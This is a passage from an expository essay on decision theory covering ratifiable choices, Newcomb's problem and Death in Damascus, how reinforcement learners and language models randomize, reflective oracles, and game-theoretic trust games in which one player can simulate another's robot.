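The buyer can't stand by any of these. The last row depends on her being free to walk away. If she had to buy one of the boxes, she would lose her dollar either way, and a coin toss between two empty boxes would be ratifiable. Buying also loses money on average if the seller catches only some of the buyers who randomize, as long as that is more than two in three, because each box is then full less than a third of the time.

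In Newcomb's problem itself, firm two-boxing remains ratifiable even with the same clause, because a player who has settled on it expects the opaque box to be empty and wants the thousand in the other.

Arntzenius thinks we can ignore predictors that react this abruptly, because the laws of physics are probably continuous and no physical system could respond to an infinitely small change in the agent's state. That may save the theorem, but it doesn't help the buyer much. Suppose the seller can only run the buyer's decision twice, and leaves both boxes empty if the two runs differ. The odds of an empty box now change smoothly, so a ratifiable choice must exist. One is to walk away with probability 0.527 and buy each box with probability 0.237. Each box is then full with probability

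0.237² + 0.527² ≈ 1/3,

which makes it worth exactly its price. The buyer's average profit is zero, the same as if she had stayed at home. If the seller runs the decision 100 times and requires every run to agree, the corresponding buyer walks away 98.9% of the time. Her choice is almost the same as refusing outright, but refusing outright is not ratifiable, because a seller who foresees it fills both boxes.

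Plommer argues that ratifiability can't be a requirement of rationality when no option satisfies it, and the adversarial offer supports this. An agent who declines to buy may believe she is giving up a $2 profit, but she keeps her dollar.

### What a learning program settles on

Some artificial agents can also end up making ratifiable choices, even though nobody programmed them to. Bell and colleagues study a common kind of reinforcement learner, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly favors the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if its choice probabilities converge, they converge to a ratifiable choice, provided that the learner keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate. If the choice were not ratifiable, another act would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would shift towards it.

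This leads the learner astray in Newcomb's problem, as its rewards against Bell and colleagues' mirroring predictor show (the prizes are 10 and 5).

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | – | 5 | 5 |

A learner that keeps experimenting finds that two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing. As it shifts towards two-boxing, the reward from both acts falls but the difference remains, so it ends up earning 5 when it could have earned 10. A learner that stops experimenting early may do better. If it happens to settle on one-boxing and never tries two-boxing again, its experience will give it no reason to switch.

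Bell and colleagues describe how this could happen to a driverless car. If the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, careful driving may be better. But once the manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The original comparison left out this effect because the effect depends on the car's policy, not on what the car does on a particular day.

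In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable choice is also the best one, but some learners can't reach it. A common design, the ε-greedy learner, takes the act with the highest estimated reward except for occasional experiments. It never chooses evenly between the two cities, so it never settles. A softmax learner, which gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with that estimate, can do better. In one test, the traveler gets 10 for escaping, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and nothing for meeting him in Damascus. The best and only ratifiable choice is to go to Aleppo with probability two-thirds, for an average of 6.67. In simulations, the softmax learner reliably found this probability if it reduced its experimenting slowly enough.

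Slow learning isn't always enough for an agent to settle on a mix. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which only an equal mix is ratifiable, but near that mix, whichever act the learner slightly favors tends to have a higher payoff. They prove that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle on any odds. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent draws from the learner's own odds. In their simulations, an ε-greedy learner kept moving from one act to another, staying longer each time. The only ratifiable choice in this game is to play all three equally, which averages −3, while a player who always chose rock would draw every game and average 0.

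### Choosing odds directly

These learners go wrong because they assign values to acts. A program could instead assign a value to each set of odds, taking into account how the odds affect the predictor. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners find the best policy among those they consider, but it is still unclear how practical the method is for complicated tasks.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses in this way. It uses infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities and judge each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. The agent compares a list of candidate policies, some of them randomized, and draws an act from the best one. In Newcomb's problem, it consistently chose the best policy, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing at the 55% accuracy threshold given earlier. Aryal and colleagues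 report that it also chose the best policies, including the randomized ones, in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

Worst-case reasoning contributed little to the agent's success in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues told the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had no competing hypotheses to consider and nothing to learn. Any program that calculated the average payoff for each set of odds would have made the same choice. They tested learning separately, on tasks resembling slot machines with no predictor, so their experiments don't show whether such an agent could learn on its own that its odds affected its rewards.

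## Could an artificial agent deliberately defeat a predictor?

Once an artificial agent has settled on good odds, it still has to choose at random with those odds in a way the predictor can't foresee. This may be harder for a program than for a person, because a predictor can copy a program. Neal points out that engineers design digital computers so that their exact state can be duplicated, even though the hardware obeys quantum physics. Suppose an agent lives in a wholly artificial environment, with no camera or other input from outside. A predictor can run a copy in the same environment on a faster computer and so predict perfectly what the agent will do, including the result of any "coin" it tosses there.

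Neal sets artificial agents aside because the standard problem is about people, and he doubts that the right choice must be the same for both. One difficulty is that a player who might be a simulation needs to know how many of her there are, and it is unclear whether running a program twice in identical conditions creates two conscious beings or one.

### Can a predictor copy a brain?

In classical physics, a predictor could measure every molecule in a person's head and calculate the rest. Quantum physics puts an obstacle in the way, called the no-cloning theorem. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a combination

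α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the measurement destroys the rest of the information. Now suppose a machine could copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the machine's effect on a combination is the same combination of its effects on the parts. So it would produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩,

whereas two separate copies of the original would be

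α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. No machine can therefore copy every unknown quantum state.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether this protects people from prediction. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, but a neuron on the verge of firing might amplify a microscopic event into a different decision. If the details that matter to thought are many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which measurement disturbs what it measures, a scan could record them all without harm, but nobody knows whether they are. Neal guesses that a simulation could be very like the person, but that for some people it would often choose differently, because their choices would depend on very fine details.

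Even if exact copying is impossible, a predictor may not need it. Neal thinks statistics about similar players can be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem. The odds of an outcome can also be calculated when it depends on quantum chance. In Aaronson's example, a forecaster with the best measurements physics allows puts the chance of a storm in Shanghai on a certain day next year at 23%. An extra butterfly might change whether the storm comes, but would hardly change the 23%. Aaronson thinks brains might be different, because a single microscopic event in them could shift the odds.

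### What would a program need?

To hide its draw, a program needs something that its copy doesn't have. This could be a physical random source, such as a Geiger counter that the program reads after the predictor makes the copy. The predictor can connect the copy to another counter, but the two counters will click at different times, so the predictor gets only a sample from the same distribution, not the program's actual draw.

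Aaronson describes a stranger source of unpredictability, a gerbil running around in a box. Motion sensors send its movements to an AI across the room, which uses them to break ties between options it rates about equally. People with a copy of the AI but no access to the gerbil can't predict how the ties will break. They may not even agree on the odds, whereas physics gives exact odds for a Geiger counter. If the traveler's coin is fair, hiding the odds from Death gives the traveler no further advantage.

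The agent also has to trust its source of randomness. A device sold as random might contain a generator whose seed the predictor chose, and its output could still pass every ordinary statistical test. A better test uses quantum physics. Two separated devices play a cooperative game in which each receives a random bit, x or y, and returns a bit, a or b. If x and y are both 1, they win when a + b is odd; otherwise, they win when it is even. Devices whose answers were fixed in advance can win at most 75% of the time, but devices that share entangled particles can win about 85%. If devices that can't communicate reliably win more than 75% of the time, their answers can't all have been fixed in advance. Engineers can use such devices to turn a short random seed into a much longer string of certified random bits.

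This test is of little use to an agent in a closed environment, because the agent can't check that there are two devices, or any at all. A predictor that controls everything the agent sees could feed made-up readings to both the agent and its copy.

The agent can also use ordinary input as a random source if the predictor doesn't have that input. For example, it might take one box if a stranger's message arrives in an even-numbered microsecond, and both otherwise. This fails if the predictor sends the message or sees it arrive before filling the box.

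The last possibility is a secret seed for a good random number generator. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any real predictor to try. But if the seed is in the agent's memory when the predictor copies the agent, the copy contains the seed too. The seed has to arrive after the copy is made, or stay in hardware that the predictor can't read.

### How chance enters a language model

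A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, turn the text so far into a score z for each possible next token. A sampling procedure then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the temperature. Finally, a random number generator picks a token according to these probabilities.

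Suppose the model is about to answer "one" or "both", and the score for "one" is higher by 1.386. At a temperature of 1, it answers "one" 80% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 94%, and at 2 it falls to 67%. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the answer with the higher score.

A predictor that has the weights, the text and the temperature can calculate the 80% probability. If it also has the random number generator's seed, it can calculate the answer itself. Without the seed, it can't calculate which answer will be drawn, so an unknown seed makes the choice unpredictable in the same way as the player's coin flip.

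Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chance affects each token they write. An early word can change the direction of the reasoning, so the probability of a given final answer is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts. A predictor with the seed needs only a single run, but one without it would have to estimate the probabilities by running the model many times, which makes it a sampling predictor.

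The model doesn't normally see the seed or set the temperature. Without another source of chance, it can one-box with probability 0.8 only by producing scores that differ by the right amount, or reasoning that ends in "one" four times out of five.

### How random are language models?

Most models are bad at choosing randomly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to make each type of random choice 200 times. It chose heads in 85% of coin tosses. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also chose certain numbers disproportionately often, and those numbers varied by family.

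GPT-4o also failed when the prompt gave it the odds. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, although it could describe the 70/30 split correctly when asked. Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. On some tasks, the top two scores differed by more than 14. By the formula above, turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

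The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of probability that would have to move for a model's answers to match the target. For the language model OLMo-2, this share was 0.24 in the raw model and rose after each of three further training stages, reaching 0.44.

Newer models have the same weakness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six of them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1/100 to 99/100. Each request began a new conversation, and the letters and their order varied. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, four always chose the letter with the higher probability, and the other two almost always did.

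Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They used it on nearly every request, and their errors fell to about what a perfect randomizer would produce in a sample of that size.

| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with the tool | Expected error of a perfect randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
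| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Without the tool, the models did no better than a program that tossed a fair coin when the odds were even and otherwise always chose the likelier letter. Such a program would have an average error of 15.4 points.

Letting the models see their earlier choices didn't make them random either. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while random choices would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent could do very well against these models by betting that they will switch.

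### Will a model use the coin?

A random source helps only if the agent chooses to use it, and uses it with the right odds. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets k, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets 1, Column gets 2 | Row gets 2, Column gets 1 |

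In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because only those odds leave Column indifferent. Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's prize should therefore change Column's behavior but not Row's.

Without the tool, the models chose the act with the bigger prize, as people tend to do. At k = 8, those that reasoned played Top in 95% to 99.7% of games, and 96% of people did the same in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. A Column player who expects this can always play Right and earn nearly 2, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. Many of the models worked out the equilibrium correctly but still picked one act. One of Gemma's replies gave a coin flip as its equilibrium strategy, followed by "But since I have to pick one," and the choice of Top.

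With the tool available, Haiku drew random numbers in nearly every game, and Foster found no clear way for an opponent to exploit Haiku or Luna. Gemma drew them in 98% of games when k was 2, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. Against Gemma and the three remaining models, an opponent who had studied a sample of their choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Nemotron was one of these three, even though it drew a number in 94% of games when k was 4 or 8, because it used the wrong odds as Column.

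Two papers from 2025 found similar differences between models. In *Failure to Mix*, which also used an asymmetric game of matching pennies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched abruptly from one act to the other where they should have changed the proportions gradually. Three other models responded irregularly and erred in other ways. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it, in a game based on a Chinese story about a horse race. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger models could be prompted to randomize, especially when told that random play was the equilibrium, but they stopped when their opponent was weak enough to exploit.

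Overall proportions can also hide a pattern. A rock-paper-scissors player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order plays each a third of the time and is easy to beat. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six models play each other for 50 rounds per pairing and, to detect such patterns, also recorded whether each move repeated the player's last one, beat it or lost to it.

A model without a tool can randomize better by drawing on the randomness of many tokens. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string first and then work out its choice from the string. In the paper's tests, a model given this prompt played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs. The programs could see every earlier move by both players, while the model could see none. The model's moves were close enough to random to protect it from being exploited.

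The method works because small amounts of chance add up. Suppose the model writes ten characters, assigns each a number, and chooses according to whether the total is even. Even if each number is odd with probability 0.7, the total is even with probability

½(1 + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.50005,

provided that the characters are independent. Those a model writes are not quite independent, but a long string still contains far more chance than one favorite number. This probably explains why Jang and colleagues got little benefit from telling GPT-4o to follow a step-by-step sampling procedure, which depended on a single "random" number that it also chose badly. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. Several models in that study tossed nearly fair coins in one language and very unfair ones in another, and most favored 3, 7 and their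 negatives when choosing from −10 to 10. Yet most produced four-digit PINs that were close to uniform.

None of this hides the draw from a predictor that has the weights and the seed, because it can reproduce the whole string. A weaker predictor can exploit the biases. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several methods that identify a model from the numbers or symbols it produces when asked to choose at random. A predictor that identified the model this way could run its own copy to learn the model's tendencies.

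### Doing the opposite

An agent without any source of chance might instead work out what the predictor expects and do something else. Suppose a program, P, makes the prediction. The agent knows P and runs it on a description of itself, which it can include in its own code using a standard programming trick. The agent then takes both boxes if P returns "one box" and takes one box if P returns "both boxes", so P is wrong either way. This holds however P works, so no prediction that the agent can compute before it has to choose is correct.

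P can't predict the agent correctly by simulating it. The simulated agent would run P, which would simulate the agent again, and so on without end. If P stops the simulation and guesses, the agent computes the guess and does the opposite.

But an agent in a closed environment can't defeat a predictor this way if the predictor has more computing power. Suppose the agent must choose within a million steps and P takes slightly longer. The agent runs out of time before P returns an answer, and does whatever its code specifies in that case, such as taking both boxes. P can simulate all million steps, including the agent's failed attempt to run P, and correctly predict two-boxing. Aaronson notes that the predictor's advantage can be small. A predictor that can take about n^2.0001 steps can simulate an agent that takes n² steps on an input of length n.

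If the agent can see the prediction, it doesn't need to compute anything. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can choose separate responses to a full box and an empty one.

| If the million is there | If it is not | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | One-boxing only |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing only |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
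| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

Neal mentions the last two players in a footnote. Even if the predictor knows exactly how the defiant player in the bottom row will respond to each prediction, it can't make a correct one, but it can choose which mistake to make. If it fills the box, she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, and if it doesn't, she takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing.

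A predictor can protect its accuracy by hiding its prediction. Aaronson suggests a sealed envelope that the player opens after choosing, or a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that the predictor can't alter later and the player can't read without a key. Newcomb's opaque box has the same effect.

### An oracle that has to toss a coin

If agents are allowed to ask for the prediction, it can't be hidden from them, but the reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues remain consistent even then. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines these oracles precisely. They answer questions about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p.

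- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
- If it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer no.
- In any other case, the oracle may answer either way, at random if necessary.

As before, a defiant program can query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and do the opposite of the answer, which forces the oracle to answer yes half the time. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, and a would be 1. A value above 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction.

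The odds needn't be even. If the program makes the same query with p = 0.8, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.2, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

The defiant program therefore can't prove the oracle wrong, but the oracle correctly predicts only the probabilities of the program's actions, not which action it will take. The program has no source of randomness of its own and behaves randomly because the oracle answers at random, so in this case the predictor, rather than the program, needs a source of unpredictable randomness.

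Nobody could build a perfect oracle of this kind. Suppose a program could calculate *a* to within one third without asking the oracle. It could then output 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. Its output would not be random, so the oracle would have to give a definite yes or no, and the calculation would be accurate enough to tell which. The program would do the opposite, making the oracle wrong. However, Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its estimate of each answer's probability and eventually get as close as one likes, although it can never determine how close it is.

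The 2016 paper's successor, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, defines the oracle more strictly. Some programs may run forever without any output, and for such a program the older definition let the oracle answer at random over a whole range of values of p. The new definition requires the oracle's answers to fit a single probability for each possible output, and it allows more than two outputs. The paper also proves that players end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if they know the rules of a repeated game and start with suitable beliefs about every strategy that a program with the oracle could follow. In some games that means randomizing, even though nothing in their reasoning requires it.

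### Does being predictable mean having no choice?

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in 2025 that you have no free will over an act if something can predict it better than chance even when you try your hardest to prevent this. Suppose someone predicts each day which side of the bed you will get out of the next morning, and you lose $100,000 if more than 75% of the predictions over a month are right. If you lose, according to the contributor, you weren't choosing freely. The contributor concluded that asking what to choose in Newcomb's problem is confused, because the problem assumes a predictor you can't defeat.

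Losing the bet shows that you lack the ability to randomize, which is different from lacking free will. Foster's models lacked this ability until they had a tool, and you could acquire it by letting a Geiger counter decide each morning. It would be odd if a decision became free because you handed it to a counter. Aaronson makes a similar point about a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. The robot would not lose its free will if someone replaced the radioactive material with a computer simulation.

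The test also gives different answers for different predictors. Someone who has the seed can foresee a language model's choice, but someone without it can't. If the seed leaks a year later, nothing about the choice has changed. Aaronson avoids this problem by calling something predictable only if a physically possible technology could predict it, or at least give accurate odds. By that standard, a program in a closed environment is predictable, while a person may or may not be. But Aaronson offers unpredictability only as a plausible requirement for free will, and admits that many people think free will doesn't require it.

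In any case, the argument fits Newcomb's problem badly. By its own standard, a correct prediction proves nothing about the freedom of someone who wasn't trying to avoid it, such as a person who gets out of bed as expected. A firm one-boxer isn't trying to avoid prediction, since she wants the predictor to get her right. If she could have defeated it with a quantum coin and chose not to, she is free by that standard. She would be unfree only if the predictor could foresee every device available to her, and most versions of the problem don't require such a predictor.

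Even then, the conclusion depends on what a free choice is. *Contingent Free Choice* distinguishes an independent choice, which is unconnected to any earlier prediction, from a contingent one, which can be fully predictable. If all of a player's attempts to randomize fail, she has no independent choice, but she can still have a contingent one, because the predictor won't expect her to take one box unless her reasoning leads her to do so. The same applies to a program that a predictor has copied. The predictor learns the program's choice by running the same calculation, so whoever writes the program still has to decide whether it should take one box or two.

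## Does unpredictability pay when others decide whether to trust the agent?

Most of the predictors so far had no choice about dealing with the agent. Newcomb's predictor prepares a box for every player, and Death always comes for the agent. But a lender or a business partner can refuse, and may do so if she can't predict what the agent will do. The agent then loses whatever it would have earned from the deal.

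*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob sends a robot, which could be any program, to deal with Alice for him. Alice may pay to simulate the robot first, perhaps by running a copy or by hiring someone to analyze its code. She then does whatever is best for her given what she has learned, breaking ties in Bob's favor. When Bob picks the robot, he knows that she chooses this way, but he doesn't know whether she will simulate it.

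### Learning the act or learning the odds

From an exact-act simulation, Alice learns what the robot will do, including the result of any coin it tosses. If the robot's coin is unpredictable, the most she can get is an odds-only simulation, which gives her the probability of each act but not the result of the toss.

Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability one third. With an exact-act simulation, Alice wins every round. With an odds-only simulation, she learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her.

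Bob could instead roll a die at home and send a robot that plays only rock, only paper or only scissors. Alice is just as uncertain before she simulates the robot, but she can now learn its move from either kind of simulation. So randomizing protects Bob against an odds-only simulation only if the robot has yet to make the random choice when Alice simulates it.

### The trust game with exact prediction

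In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan, which Bob can use to make a $40,000 profit. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob split the profit. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob earns more by defecting if Alice trusts him and loses nothing by defecting if she doesn't. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

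Now let her buy an exact-act simulation for 2. It would be nice if Alice always simulated and the robot always cooperated, for payoffs of 18 and 20. But if Alice were sure of the robot, she would save the 2 and trust it blindly, and if she always trusted it blindly, Bob would send one that defects. In equilibrium, both of them randomize. Let d be the probability that the robot defects. Alice's options are worth

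20 − 120d if she trusts blindly, and

20(1 − d) − 2 if she simulates and walks out on a defector.

Alice's expected payoffs from trusting blindly and from simulating are equal when d, the probability that the robot defects, is 2%. Bob gets 20 from a cooperative robot either way, while a defecting robot earns him 100 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. He is therefore indifferent between the two robots when she simulates 80% of the time. At these probabilities, Alice gets 17.6 on average and Bob gets 20.

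Alice has to simulate 80% of the time to keep Bob indifferent, at any cost up to about 16.7, above which she would rather walk out. As the cost falls, Bob's robots defect less often, and Alice gets the whole benefit. At a cost of 1, they defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove that exact-act simulation helps in any such game where both players would do better than in every existing equilibrium if Bob could commit to an act in advance. Except in some games with ties, if simulating Bob lowers Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, it adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the old ones. They may still not reach it. In the loan example, it remains an equilibrium for Bob to send robots that nearly always defect and for Alice to walk out without looking.

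### Why the odds are not enough

The result fails if Alice can learn only the probability r that the robot cooperates. Trusting it is then worth 20r − 100(1 − r) to her, which is positive when r is above 5/6. If she trusts the robot, Bob earns 20r + 100(1 − r), or 100 − 80r, so he wants r to be as low as she will accept.

| Cooperation rate | Alice's average, after paying 2 to simulate | Bob's average |
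|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | −2 | 33.3 |

Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He realizes that Alice won't walk out over a 1% chance of defection, so he lowers the rate to 99%. The same reasoning takes him down to 85%, where Alice only just recovers the cost of simulating. He can go lower still, because by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back. All that matters to her then is whether the loan itself is worth making, and it is, down to 100/120, or 83.3%. (Kovařík and colleagues print 83.5%, which looks like a slip.)

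At this point simulating is no longer worthwhile for Alice. Bob earns more from the 83.3% robot than from any that cooperates more often, whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly, so he never sends one of those. After simulating, Alice can therefore get at most zero from a deal, which doesn't cover the 2 she paid to simulate. She stops simulating, which returns them to the original game, where Bob's best response to blind trust is a robot that always defects. The only equilibrium outcome is that she walks out, and Bob gets nothing, whereas he would have got 20 under exact-act simulation.

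This can happen even if Bob isn't especially greedy. If Alice simulates, he gains from each reduction in the rate, and he can't credibly promise to stop at 95% because she knows he would do better with 94%.

### What partial trust changes

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has an option between full trust and none. She might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. This leaves less profit to share, but the robot can also steal less.

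| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If Alice knows r, full trust is worth 120r − 100 to her and partial trust is worth 35r − 25. These are equal when r is 75/85, or 88.2%, and below that she switches from full to partial trust. Bob therefore lowers r no further than 88.2%, where full trust earns him 29.4 and partial trust only 11.8. Lowering r further would earn him at most 14.3, because Alice would trust him only partially and would walk out below 71.4%.

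Alice still makes money at that point, because a loan to the 88.2% robot is worth 5.9 to her and simulating costs her 2. In the first game, Bob could reduce her payoff until trusting was no better than leaving. Here she turns to partial trust well before that, so Bob has to let her keep enough to prevent it.

Alice still can't simulate every time, because Bob would then send only 88.2% robots and she would have nothing to learn. In equilibrium, Bob sends an 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates in 9 cases out of 29 (31%) and otherwise offers partial trust. When she simulates, she gives the first kind of robot full trust and walks out on the second. Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Both would do better with exact-act simulation, which could give them 17.6 and 20, but their equilibrium payoffs are still much better than nothing.

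Lending a smaller amount would not have the same effect. If partial trust halved every payoff, Alice would gain 10 or lose 50. Full and partial trust would become worthless to her at the same rate, 83.3%, and Bob would again lower his robot to that rate. Kovařík and colleagues show that partial trust must give her a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Full trust must also be worth enough to Bob that he prefers earning it to exploiting partial trust.

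### Where else does simulation help?

Alice has to keep her level of trust hidden from the robot. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the robot sees her move before it acts, and never chooses a response that is worse for both of them than some other response, odds-only simulation never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to the original ones. Bob can program the robot to treat Alice badly after every move except one, and just well enough after that one that she accepts. She then gets no more than she could have secured by herself, so she gains nothing to make up for the expense of simulating. The first version of the loan is a game of this kind, because the robot has no decision to make if Alice walks out.

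Odds-only simulation can also help people who have to coordinate. If the players only need to make the same choice, simulation prevents some mismatches, but they could do just as well by agreeing on a choice. Simulation helps more when they also need to trust each other. In one example, Alice and Bob each pick one of two versions of a deal, and they get nothing if their picks differ. Either can opt out in advance for a payoff of 1. In both versions, cooperation gives each of them 20, while defection gives Alice −99 and Bob 40. If Alice walks out after they match, she gets 9 in the first version or 10 in the second, but Bob gets −99.

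Without simulation, Bob expects Alice to walk out, so both opt out at the start and get 1 each. With odds-only simulation at a cost of 2, they can reach an equilibrium in which Alice averages about 7.8 and Bob about 21.7. Bob usually sends a robot for the second version, which Alice prefers, and sometimes one for the first, in which she would accept slightly more defection. This gives Alice a reason to simulate, because trusting Bob without simulating fails whenever she picks the wrong version. Bob can't defect much, because Alice would walk out on a robot that defected more than about 8% of the time in the second version or 9% in the first.

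Exact-act simulation may do harm when the robot has something to hide. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob can start a company that would earn them 100 each. Bob will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Normally Alice wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to prison. If she could easily simulate Bob's choice of password, she would steal the money, so Bob refuses to start the company. With an odds-only simulation, she would learn only that he picks the letters at random. The 2024 paper adds such a password to the partial-trust game. In that version, odds-only simulation helps both players, but exact-act simulation does not.

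There is probably no simple test for whether odds-only simulation helps in a given game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard, so a fast method for answering it in every game would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Exact-act simulation is easier to analyze. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

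### Shading the odds against a fixed rule

Bob's shading is the same trick that gains a Newcomb player up to $500 against a threshold predictor. It works in Newcomb's problem because the predictor keeps to its rule however little it gets in return. As Kovařík and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, writers on the problem generally treat the predictor's behavior as fixed. Alice can choose her behavior, and she stops predicting and lending when Bob leaves her with no profit.

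Giving Alice a fixed rule in the first trust game shows how much this matters. Suppose she can commit to trusting a simulated robot only if its cooperation rate reaches some minimum, but can still skip the simulation. Then 98% of the time Bob sends a robot that just meets the minimum, and the rest of the time he sends one that always defects.

| Minimum cooperation rate | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bob's average |
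|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 95% | 76% | 11.7 | 24 |
| 90% | 72% | 5.8 | 28 |
| 86% | 69% | 1.1 | 31.2 |
| 83.3% (no binding rule) | never | 0 | 0 |

If Alice's rule is fixed and leaves her some profit, Bob can earn up to about 11 more with an unpredictable coin than with a robot that always cooperates. Without a fixed rule, he loses the full 20 by using the coin.

The first row is a version of Nozick's punishing clause, because Alice turns away any robot that uses chance to decide whether to repay her. Unlike a predictor whose only goal is accuracy, she has a reason to adopt the clause, since it makes both her and Bob better off. But she is tempted to make an exception for a 99% robot, because lending to it is worth 18.8 to her and refusing is worth nothing. Kovařík and colleagues assume in both papers that she always would. However, a lender who deals with many robots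 has a reason to refuse, since one exception would encourage other owners to send robots that randomize.

### When would Bob give up the coin?

If Alice can't bind herself, Bob can solve the problem by using a robot that doesn't randomize. Its cooperation rate is either 0 or 1, so an odds-only simulation reveals what it will do. That returns the players to the equilibrium worth 17.6 to Alice and 20 to Bob. Bob could achieve the same effect by handing over the seed of the robot's random number generator, provided the robot has no other source of chance.

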